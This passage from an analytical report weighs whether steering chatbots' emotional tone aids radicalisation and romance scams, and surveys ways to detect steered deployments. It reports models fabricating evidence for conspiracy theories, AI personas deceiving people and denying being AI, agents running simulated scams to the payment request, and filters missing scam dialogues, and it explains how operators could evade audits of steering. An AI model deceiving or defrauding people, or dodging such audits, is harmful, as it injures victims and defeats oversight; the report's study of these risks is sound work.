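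Akbulut and colleagues directly examined fear and guilt in a study of harmful manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or getting someone to choose a risky investment. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. They call this "explicit steering", but they used a system prompt and did not alter the model's activations.

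In the conversations about policy, the instruction raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it did not change people's beliefs or actions significantly more than the hidden goal alone did. In other areas, the extra manipulation did have an effect. It strengthened the existing preferences of more people in the investment task and led more people to switch their preference between two health supplements.

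Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change what people believed or did. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Making people doubt their surroundings, such as institutions or information, was associated with more belief change. So was "othering", which means portraying some group as alien or bad. An extremist would want to use othering anyway, and it depends more on what the chatbot says about the group than on its tone.

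A chatbot may also influence people who don't find it especially pleasant. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that researchers set up to shift people's moral judgements. The 53 participants rated it about as likeable and convincing as a control chatbot. A sample that small could hide a modest difference, but the result is a reason not to use likeability to measure influence.

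### Conspiracy beliefs in both directions

Conspiracy theories are more closely related to radicalisation than party politics or charity are, since many extremist movements depend on them. They are also a hard test for the view that facts persuade, because many psychologists have argued that people hold such beliefs for emotional or social reasons and that evidence therefore cannot change their minds.

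Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this by removing one ingredient at a time from conversations in which a model argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
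| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants think they are in a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model's goal in advance | 9.1 |
| The model uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did significantly worse than the standard one. The others may also have differed somewhat from the standard version, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. A model that could not use evidence could still use rapport, stories and appeals to feeling, and with these it achieved about a third of the usual effect. When the researchers analysed the models' text, larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, but not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

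People who trusted AI more before the conversation changed their beliefs more, by about two points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. But people with low trust still changed by more than ten points. An operator who used a steering vector to make a chatbot sound trustworthy might persuade people slightly more, if the tone did make them trust it.

The same approach can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for it or against it. These are the average changes in belief on the same scale:

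| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safety training removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth until the researchers told it to be accurate. This suggests that the models promoted conspiracy theories the same way they debunked them, by supplying many apparent facts. When the model with no safety training argued for a theory, about a quarter of its checkable claims were false. Participants rated it as more collaborative than the version that argued against the theory, and they thought its arguments were better, perhaps because it supported something they already half believed.

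One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After talking to standard GPT-4o, which made up evidence for the idea, the participant was 99% sure. The researchers then used a second conversation to correct the false claims, and the figure fell to 10%. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, corrections lowered belief by an average of 19 points and left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. But participants received these corrections immediately, as part of the study. Someone convinced by an extremist's chatbot would probably not hear one so soon, if at all.

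Debunking one conspiracy theory does little to protect people against the next. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations in which a model argued against conspiracy theories about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations did not make people less likely to believe conspiracy theories about a mass shooting that happened soon afterwards. They may have slightly reduced belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but the evidence was borderline.

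Safety training can block this kind of abuse on a closed model, but does not always. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Neither safety training nor an instruction to be accurate would stop someone who runs an open-weight model.

### From belief to violence

Courts have documented at least one case in which a chatbot encouraged someone who was planning an attack. Genç and colleagues mention a plot to assassinate a head of state among the harms linked to chatbots. The best-known such plot is Jaswant Singh Chail's. He broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika in the weeks before. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.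 A judge sentenced him to nine years in 2023.

The prosecution said that Chail had earlier applied for military and police posts to get close to the royal family. The chatbot therefore seems to have encouraged an existing plan, and nobody can know whether he would have gone ahead without it. It was an ordinary commercial companion, and no extremist had set it up to recruit him. The danger in his case came from the chatbot's affection and agreement, and there is little sign that it used arguments to persuade him.

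This pattern is worth taking seriously because, in the petition experiments, the chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause but increased signing mainly among people who already did. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker than the main results. If it applies more widely, an extremist could get further by pushing sympathisers to act than by converting opponents. Sympathisers also far outnumber those who ever act.

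A warm and sycophantic tone could be most useful to an extremist when users already hold the desired view and only hesitate to act on it. Agreeing with users makes it harder to change their minds, but it could encourage these users to act. A companion chatbot that endorses delusions might also endorse a grievance, and its encouragement might carry more weight because people become more attached to warm chatbots. Steering could plausibly contribute to radicalisation in this way, but nobody has tested this.

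The petition results are weak evidence about violence. Signing takes a minute, is legal and carries almost no risk, and many people would approve of it. An attack takes planning and goes against strong moral inhibitions, and the attacker may be imprisoned or killed. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the actions they measured were fairly easy to take and that the effects may not extend to ones with higher stakes. Some people may even sign a petition as a peaceful alternative to more drastic action.

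Violence is also too rare for this kind of trial to detect. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who sympathise with a cause would commit an attack, and that a chatbot doubled the risk. Among 15,000 sympathisers, the expected number of attacks would be 0.15 without the chatbot and 0.3 with it, so there would most likely be none in either case. A chatbot that reached millions of people could still cause deaths at that rate, so the absence of evidence from experiments is not very reassuring.

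Even much milder actions may not follow from a change in belief. In one of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot had a large effect on what people wrote when it argued against the theory, but little effect when it argued for it. A chatbot may make people more inclined to believe something without making them ready to say so in public, let alone act on it.

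None of these experiments asked a model to recruit people for a violent group or to justify an attack, and there is an ethical reason for this. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot defend causing real harm to the people they study, which is why they used invented investments and food supplements. A test could still measure how willing a model is to produce extremist persuasion, without showing it to anyone vulnerable. The conspiracy experiments included a check of this kind, which recorded whether the model tried to persuade in the direction it was told to. A high score on such a test shows that the model would make the attempt, but not how many people it would convince.

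### No trial of steered emotion

All of these studies changed their chatbots' behaviour through prompts, training or selecting among finished replies. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to chatbots with different strengths of steered emotion and then measured whether they changed their beliefs or complied with the chatbot's requests.

The closest studies measured outcomes other than persuasion or radicalisation. Kirk and colleagues published results on appeal, attachment and wellbeing. Diallo and colleagues asked only how readers judged the text. Chebrolu and colleagues had their steered model negotiate with another model. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), researchers made a small Qwen model warmer or colder by adjusting a single value inside it. People compared its messages only for how close or distant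 they seemed.

The effects of prompting a model to sound emotional are an imperfect guide to the effects of steering it, because a fixed steering vector does not adapt to the conversation. The persistent emotional tone might wear down a user's resistance over several weeks, or it might become tiresome. Steering towards emotion could also lead the model to make fewer factual claims, much as steering for one part of empathy sometimes weakened another. Because factual claims do the most to change people's minds, this would tend to make the model less persuasive.

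An operator could try to avoid this by putting the facts in a prompt and setting the tone with a vector, but the studies of prompted models suggest that the vector would add little. Donations did not differ significantly between emotional and rational approaches, and eight quite different strategies produced similar numbers of signatures. A vector would have to affect people very differently from a prompt to add more than a few percentage points to either. It might do so for people who already agree with the operator and talk to the chatbot for months, but none of these experiments included such people.

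## Estimating what steering would add to scams

A chatbot's tone has far longer to influence someone in a romance scam than in any persuasion experiment, because the victim may talk to the same "partner" every day for months. In the most organised version, the scammers recommend an investment on a fake trading platform and keep the money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues call this romance-baiting in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), where they tested whether a chatbot could do much of the scammers' work.

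The losses are large but hard to measure. Americans reported losing nearly $1 billion to romance scams in 2025, up 38% in a year, according to FBI data in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. People over 60 lost more than half of that. Investment scams involving AI cost Americans $632 million in the same year (Chowdhury, 2026, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*). Many victims never report a fraud. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites an official US estimate that, allowing for unreported cases, fraud of every kind may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. None of these figures measures how much a chatbot's tone contributed.

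### Where warmth and urgency come in

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages:

1. **Contact.** Scammers message people in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
2. **Trust-building.** For weeks or months they send daily messages, offer emotional support and tell an invented life story that includes success as an investor.
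3. **Extraction.** They introduce the fake platform, which shows large gains and lets the victim withdraw a little money. They then press for bigger investments and invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw more.

Warmth matters most while a scammer is building trust, and urgency matters most when asking for money. *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes a case that involved both. Jean Booth had never met her online boyfriend "Donnie" or spoken to him on the phone. On the day he was due to visit, he wrote that he was stuck without a plane ticket, scared and in danger, and asked her for money again. The emergency gave her a reason to pay at once, but it would have meant little to someone who wasn't already attached to him.

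Other scams need to stir strong feelings much sooner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who try to make people excited about a deal or alarmed about an unpaid bill, sometimes in the very first message. A fake tax demand, for example, depends on urgency from the start and hardly needs warmth.

### What insiders say about AI

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking, but 30 were managers, money launderers, AI specialists or others in senior roles. In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting targets and building trust. They mostly typed messages from scripts, which a language model could plausibly do. The 87% figure comes from only one division, though, and the researchers identified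 more than 500 suspected scam sites.

The researchers asked about AI in 34 of the later interviews, and everyone they asked said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, draft replies and polish the tone. Some managers also gave workers libraries of successful prompts, including one that asked for a translation in a "warm affectionate tone". These scammers were therefore already using written instructions to control warmth.

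The insiders also described strict orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A SecurityBrief UK report suggests that some scammers use them anyway, citing the security company Tenable, which names DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, as examples of what romance scammers use. The fear makes sense for a Chinese chatbot website but much less for downloaded weights, which can run without sending anything to the developer. If scammers come to recognize this difference, more of them will have the access that steering requires.

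No one described a fully automated scam. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than commercial models, and that senior specialists always took over at the extraction stage.

### A chatbot that people trusted more than a person

To test the trust-building stage, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o. Both partners followed a similar plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

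Overall, the volunteers trusted the AI more than they trusted the human partners (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and not significant for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076). The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Most volunteers sent far more messages to the AI. One described it as "a very good listener", and another said talking to it was "almost addictive".

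The compliance result is weaker than it looks. In a group of 22, those percentages represent about ten people and four people. A gap of that size is statistically significant on an exact test for paired yes-or-no outcomes only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human's app was a puzzle game and the AI's was a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. Another ten people dropped out before the end.

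The comparison also differed from a real scam in several ways. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. The conversations were platonic, and the study required people to keep talking, while a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is a much smaller decision than transferring savings. Gressel and colleagues argue that typical victims would be easier to deceive than their volunteers, who were probably more familiar with technology. That is plausible, but people who volunteer for a study may be unusually willing to do as they are asked.

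The researchers used commercial models with a written persona. They had no access to the weights and added no steering vector, so if the result holds up in a larger trial, it will show how much trust a scammer can win without steering.

The researchers also tested whether the persona would survive direct questions by asking three closed models, playing the same character, whether they were AIs. They asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each, and all 300 replies kept up the pretence. Resistance to such questions is one of the main reasons to use steering, but in this test prompting alone left no room for improvement. The questions were blunt and each came in a fresh session, so a victim who probed for weeks might still get a model to admit it was an AI.

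### Why safety filters missed it

Gressel and colleagues then checked whether three common safety filters would notice such conversations. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them for realism. They also tested other scams and ordinary chats. If a filter objected to any message, they counted the whole conversation as flagged:

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
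|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers report a 0.0% detection rate for romance-baiting because every flag on those dialogues was a mistake. One filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The dialogues covered only contact and trust-building, so they contained no demand for money, and almost any single message could have come from a real friend. Two of the filters were designed to detect abusive language, not fraud.

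A warmth vector could hardly help a scammer evade filters that already miss everything. Urgency is riskier for the scammer because Llama Guard caught nearly all of the tax scams, which used urgent, threatening language. Someone who runs their own model can leave out the filter, but a messaging platform could still filter incoming messages.

### What an automated scam costs

The insiders' claim that forced labour is cheaper than AI may already be out of date. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, estimate that a moderately sized open model can cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. They gave AI agents a simulated dating site, social network and email service, and had them try to run the whole scam.

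EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that researchers tested 19 models ten times each. In 21 of the 190 attempts, the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. All 21 used open models. The leading closed models generally stopped earlier, and some small models weren't capable enough to finish. Running the model cost an average of about $0.20 per successful attempt.

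That figure is low partly because the researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply. Real people get suspicious, lose interest or take months to persuade, and a real scammer also pays for accounts, equipment and help with moving the money. But even if a real victim needed a hundred times as much text, the model would still cost only about $20, and victims of romance-baiting often lose tens of thousands. The 11% success rate could be too low, because the researchers didn't try to get around the models' safety training or adapt the set-up to each model.

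The estimate and the insiders' accounts can both be right. The insiders were mostly comparing commercial models in 2024 and 2025 with workers whom the compounds held in debt. A small gang has no captive workforce, so automation probably saves it more than it saves a compound.

Chatbots can be cheaper still in simpler frauds. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had ten models play dishonest sellers who asked for an advance fee on an online marketplace, while other models played the buyers. Roughly 60% of the 1,200 chats ended in payment, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. Eight of the ten models ran the scam when asked, sometimes even when they recognised it as a scam. Simulated buyers may be far easier to fool than people, so the result is better evidence that models will run such a scam than that they can fool people with it.

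This seems to conflict with the finding that leading closed models resist romance scams, but the tasks were different. Running an entire romance scam includes asking the victim for money, which makes the fraud obvious. A model that is only told to chat, translate or sell a bicycle may have little reason to refuse. Gressel and colleagues got closed models to build trust for the same reason.

Open weights matter more when a request is explicitly criminal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much practical help text models give with fraud, and 88.5% of the responses scored low for practical help. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safety training. So open-weight models can lower a scammer's costs and refuse fewer requests.

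### What scammers use now

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers sent to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people, using software built on American companies' AI models. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. At that pace, he can hardly have had a real conversation with most of them, so the software probably helped mainly by letting one worker contact and sort through so many people.

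OpenAI's February report describes an operation in Cambodia that used a similar mixture of people and software. An AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist for a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. It then sent them to the messaging app Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation alongside automated replies. Finally, a "mentor" pressed them to make larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and that targeted advertising played a large part in attracting them.

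A second network from the same report posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. Its workers used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but they also asked it to write in the style of a lawyer, an example of how the most convincing tone isn't always warm.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers another Cambodian network that combined romance, investment, gambling and fake police demands. The scammers used romantic language, asked victims to keep secrets and urged them to act before invented bonuses expired. Their own messages suggest they had contacted hundreds of people. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

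The largest of these cases was a network of fake dating apps, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to KSL, a group based in China built more than 20 apps and filled them with over 4,700 AI personas. In two weeks, the personas and at least 25,000 people sent about 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 per person, which is enough for a daily conversation. Anthropic (2025) had already described a romance scam bot that ran on AI models.

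Activation steering does not appear in any of these accounts. Its absence from the two AI companies' reports is weak evidence that scammers don't use it, because the companies mainly see activity on their own services and would usually miss a gang running an open-weight model on its own machines. The interviews are more informative, because people who worked inside the compounds would have had some chance of hearing about it. They described ChatGPT accounts and shared prompts, but low-level workers might not have known how a specialist had set up a model.

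### How steering compares with lower costs

A simple equation helps to separate the effect of cheaper labour from the effect of a more persuasive tone:

victims = (B / c) × p

A scammer with budget B, who spends c on each target and has a chance p of getting money from each, can expect to defraud Bp/c people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang has $100,000, spends $10 per target and gets money from 1% of them. It can pursue 10,000 people and expect to defraud 100. If automation cuts the cost by 90%, to $1 per target, the same budget produces 1,000 victims. If steering instead raises the chance of payment by a tenth, to 1.1%, it produces 110. To match the effect of automation, steering would have to raise the chance of payment tenfold, to 10%.

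Steering probably doesn't reduce the cost, because it doesn't shorten the conversation. Finding a good vector may even raise the cost slightly.

Steering is also unlikely to help scammers reach more people. For that they need accounts, advertising, ways to launder money, and specialists for the final stage. These limits make persuasion more valuable, because a gang already contacting as many people as it can will get more victims only by persuading a larger share of them. Even a small gain would matter. If every romance scammer in the United States raised that share by a tenth, reported losses would grow by at most roughly $100 million a year, though the tenth is a hypothetical figure.

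### Whether a warmer scammer would earn more

Nobody has measured how a steering vector changes the share of people who pay, so any figure is a guess. The petition experiments give some idea of the scale, since the results for eight very different strategies were all within about a fifth of the average. Changing only the tone should matter less than changing the strategy, so an estimated increase of a tenth is probably high.

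Steering would also have little warmth left to add. The prompted agent in the week-long trial already seemed more caring than the humans it was compared with, and warmth appeals most at a moderate level, which ordinary chatbots may have reached. Too much warmth can also reveal the scam. One volunteer in the trial briefly suspected that the partner was an AI "because of how nice and caring his answers are".

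Warmer models also tend to be more sycophantic. This could make them better at keeping a target in the relationship but worse at getting the target to invest, because they might agree that an investment sounds risky instead of answering the doubt with confidence.

Other considerations suggest that steering could add more. Scammers look for lonely and trusting people, who may respond to warmth more strongly than the average volunteer. Their conversations can also last for months, long enough for the effect of a small difference in tone to build up or for a prompted persona to slip. A steered persona would keep its tone better than a prompted one if the victim tried to change it, but this may seldom matter because people rarely ask someone they love to be less warm.

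Steering for warmth would probably increase the number of victims by a few percent at most, and could easily reduce it. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, and a large trial in which people risked their own money could overturn it.

### Whether steering would add urgency

The case for steering is even weaker in the extraction stage of a large operation. Gressel and colleagues heard in all 145 interviews that experienced people handle this stage, because a mistake can waste weeks of work. They expect this to continue even if software takes over the earlier conversations. These specialists may use a model to draft or translate messages, as the "mentors" in Cambodia did, but they choose the timing and the story themselves.

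The pressure in a scam comes mainly from what the scammer claims, which a steering vector can't supply. Donnie's message worked because he was supposedly stranded, and a bonus is urgent because it expires tonight. The scammer also has to alternate between pressure and reassurance, such as by congratulating the victim on a small profit before asking for more, and a written instruction works better than a vector for these shifts.

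Urgency vectors might be more useful to a lone scammer who uses an open-weight model for fast frauds, such as fake tax demands or calls for help from a relative. The model would handle the whole conversation, and a frightened tone could matter from the first line. But the strongest steering towards fear also made text harder to follow. The message would still have to get past any filter on the messaging platform, and the victim's bank can delay a suspicious transfer however the scammer produced the message.

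## Detecting a steered deployment

A chatbot's steering vector is easier to detect with more access to the system. A victim sees only the chat text. A researcher can send the service thousands of test queries, a regulator may get to inspect the running system, and police who seize a server can examine the weights. Scammers are unlikely to provide access voluntarily.

### Reading the chat text

Steering changes more than its target trait. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards or away from behaviours such as seeking wealth as they answered about 8,300 questions. An AI judge scored the steered and unsteered replies on 15 features of discourse. Of 495 comparisons (one for each model, question set and feature), 86% showed a significant change.

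In the comparisons for each feature, steering made replies more ambiguous 94% of the time, more contradictory 91%, richer in metaphor 76% and more repetitive 61%. It reduced formality and supporting evidence more often than it increased them. It did not shift emotional tone in a consistent direction, but these vectors were not built to change tone.

Strong steering leaves more obvious signs. Bas and Novak found that steered models repeated themselves or ignored the user's question to display the trait. One steered model's compliment to a user who asked about sledding is a mild example.

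These traces are hard to use in practice. Adarsh and colleagues compared each steered reply with the same model's unsteered reply to the same question, but a victim sees only the steered reply. Ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor were uncommon overall, so many steered replies contain none of them. Plenty of people and unsteered chatbots also write vaguely or repeat themselves.

Moderate steering is harder to notice. In the calibration study by Kirk and colleagues, raters saw no significant loss of coherence at any of the strengths tested. An operator could also use a second vector to correct side effects in the text. Adarsh and colleagues used one to return a disturbed feature to its original level, which worked in 78% of the cases they tried and left the steered behaviour in place in about 93%. It worked least well on repetition (48%), so repetition may be the sign most likely to remain.

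Someone reading an affectionate message can't tell whether its warmth came from a steering vector, a prompt, fine-tuning or the model's default manner. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes interventions that learn from examples of successful prompting, and as this imitation improves, steered text will look more like prompted text. By 2025, ordinary chatbots were also about as warm as a lightly steered one.

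### Sending test queries

An investigator who can query a service can compare the distribution of its replies with that of a reference model, a trusted copy of the original release. Comparing single replies doesn't work because a model's output is partly random. Researchers developed these tests to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve a cheaper one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) provides a template for detecting altered models. The researchers sent the same 25 prompts to two models and counted how many positions in each pair of replies held the same token. If replies from the same model match each other more than replies from different models do, the two models probably differ. With about 10 replies per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models. Most of the alterations were watermarks or quantization (storing the weights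 with less precision to save memory).

The same test detected a fine-tuned model more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were snippets of Wikipedia. None of these studies included tests on a steering vector. But steering vectors change word probabilities, as fine-tuning does, so a vector strong enough to change the tone noticeably should be detectable too.

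Newer tests need few queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask for an arbitrary choice, such as a number or a colour, and sends each one 50 times. Models give some answers more often than others, and which answers these are differs between models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the suspect service picks it in 20 of 50. If the two had the same habits, the best estimate of how often they pick 7 would be 620/1,050, or 59%, and the suspect should have picked it about 29.5 times. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures the gap, summed over both services and both outcomes (7 or another number):

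χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The result is 7.9, which would happen by chance about once in 200 tests (p = 0.005). To combine the five prompts, the researchers turn each p-value into tan(π(0.5 − p)), take the average and convert it back to a p-value. If the other four prompts show no evidence of steering (p = 0.5 for each), the combined p-value is 0.025, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A single revealing prompt can therefore be enough to flag a service.

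In a closer look at four current models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost less than five cents.

### What a hidden system prompt does to the tests

That accuracy depends on both services using the same settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its instructions, the test often flagged it. The test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time when the model was told to answer in lowercase. With larger changes, such as adding a persona, it flagged GPT-6 Sol every time and GLM-5.3 at least 94% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash passed under a few of the larger changes but failed under most.

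This is a serious problem for detecting steering, because nearly every companion app or scam bot has a system prompt that outsiders don't know. An alarm then shows only that the service differs from the bare model, which the investigator already knew. Miao and colleagues say that the test cannot identify the cause of a mismatch.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder for the operator to notice, because it sends 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once. For every prompt, the test ranks the service's reply among 100 replies from the reference model by how unexpected their wording is for the reference model. If the service is running the reference model unchanged, the ranks spread evenly. The test reliably detected fine-tuning and hidden prompts that switch off a model's safety limits, but often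 missed 8-bit quantization. It has the same limitation as the previous test, because a hidden prompt asking for warmth and a warmth vector could both set it off.

An investigator who obtains the system prompt can give it to the reference model too. Any remaining difference is then more suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the deployment was steered. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same open models, with every model set to always pick the most likely token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. In 2024, Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for departing from Meta's released weights, but nobody suggested that those companies were manipulating their users.

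Operators can also evade the tests by answering anything that looks like a test query with the unmodified model, or by steering only some conversations. Cai and colleagues found that when one reply in five came from a quantized model, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged the service hardly more often than an honest one. A companion app that steered only when users tried to leave, or a scammer who steered only with promising targets, would be just as hard to catch. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied such tests to resold models, warns that passing one does not certify a service as faithful.

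### Watching the activations

Steering and prompting seem to produce different activations, which someone with access to the running system can inspect. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes two kinds of search for a text prompt that would put a model in the same internal state as a steering vector does. The results suggest that no such prompt exists, though nobody could try every possible one. If this holds generally, the activations can reveal steering even when the text looks ordinary.

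One way to check them comes from *DiFR* (2025), a method for verifying that a provider ran the model it claims. As the model writes, the operator saves a compressed record of its activations:

f = Pa

For each token, the operator records Pa, where a is the list of the model's activations and P is a random matrix that reduces it to a much shorter list. A trusted verifier runs the original model on the same text and compares its results with the operator's record. In the toy model used earlier, steering changed the activations from (1, 3, 1) to (2, 3, 1). If P is the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0), the verifier computes 3.0 but finds 3.6 in the operator's record.

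The verifier needs the whole conversation, including the system prompt, and has to trust the operator to save the real activations. A dishonest operator could write the reply with steering on, then run the unsteered model over the finished text and save those activations instead. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) calls a similar trick with a cheaper model "laundering". To catch the swapped activations, the verifier must also check whether the unsteered model would have chosen those tokens. *DiFR* has a separate test for this.

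Monitoring can also look for a trait, whatever its source. Bas and Novak suggest "watchdog" classifiers that read the activations and raise an alarm when a model drifts towards something like sycophancy. These would react to flattery caused by a system prompt as well as by a steering vector, so they could help stop the flattery in either case, but an alarm alone would not prove steering.

### Proving which program ran

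Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic evidence of which program a computer is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The processor runs the program in an isolated area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's operating system cannot tamper with it.
2. It calculates a hash of the program's initial code and configuration. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if any part of the input changes.
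3. The investigator sends a random number. The processor returns a report containing the hash and that number, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The investigator checks the signature, makes sure the number is the one they sent, so that the operator can't reuse an old report, and compares the hash with that of an approved program.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. A program that adds an affection vector to every token can pass. The attested hash is useful only if someone has read the source code and can build a program from it with the same hash. The hash covers what the program contained at launch, so the auditor also has to check that the program cannot load a vector later.

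The technology does not slow the model much. When Cai and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. The main obstacle is that the operator has to agree to it.

Song's system doesn't need special hardware. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, the hidden prompt and the rule for picking tokens, without revealing them, and attaches a proof to each reply. An ordinary computer can check a proof in about a hundredth of a second, but generating one took about 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

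Song designed the system to catch providers who skip work to save money, but steering saves no money. At the default settings, a reply passes if less than half of the compute used to produce it departs from the commitment. Adding one vector at one layer directly changes only a tiny share of the computation, so a steered reply would quite possibly pass. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would raise the number of spot checks per reply from 315 to 2,073, and might still not catch the steering.

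### Comparing the weights

An operator can make steering permanent by building the vector into the model's parameters. A fixed vector at a fixed strength adds the same numbers every time, so it has the same effect as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output.

Anyone who has both the deployed weights and the original release can find this change. An auditor can quickly check for differences by comparing the hashes of the two files, given a trustworthy hash of the original. If the hashes differ, the auditor can subtract the original parameters from the deployed ones. In the toy model, this would leave only a constant (1, 0, 0) at one layer, which is 0.5 times the warmth vector (2, 0, 0). The auditor could then add this constant to a clean copy to see how the tone changes, or work out which words it makes more likely, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for Claude.

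Other changes are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning usually alters many parameters slightly and leaves no single vector to extract. Quantization changes nearly all parameters, usually for innocent reasons, and its rounding errors would make an added constant harder to detect.

Comparing a model's weights with the original release, by hash or by subtraction, can rule out fine-tuning and a vector built into the weights, but not a vector that the program adds only at run time. That vector may be in a separate file of a few thousand numbers or in the code that runs the model, so investigators who seize a server need to keep the program, its settings and any small files stored with it, as well as the model.

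### Models trained to notice steering

Models can also be trained to detect their own steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it stood for. They trained the models on vectors for 500 concepts, mixed with random vectors, misleading prompts and clean inputs, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives on clean inputs.

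The training had an awkward side effect. The researchers also used steering to push models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and this worked better on the trained versions of all five models they tested:

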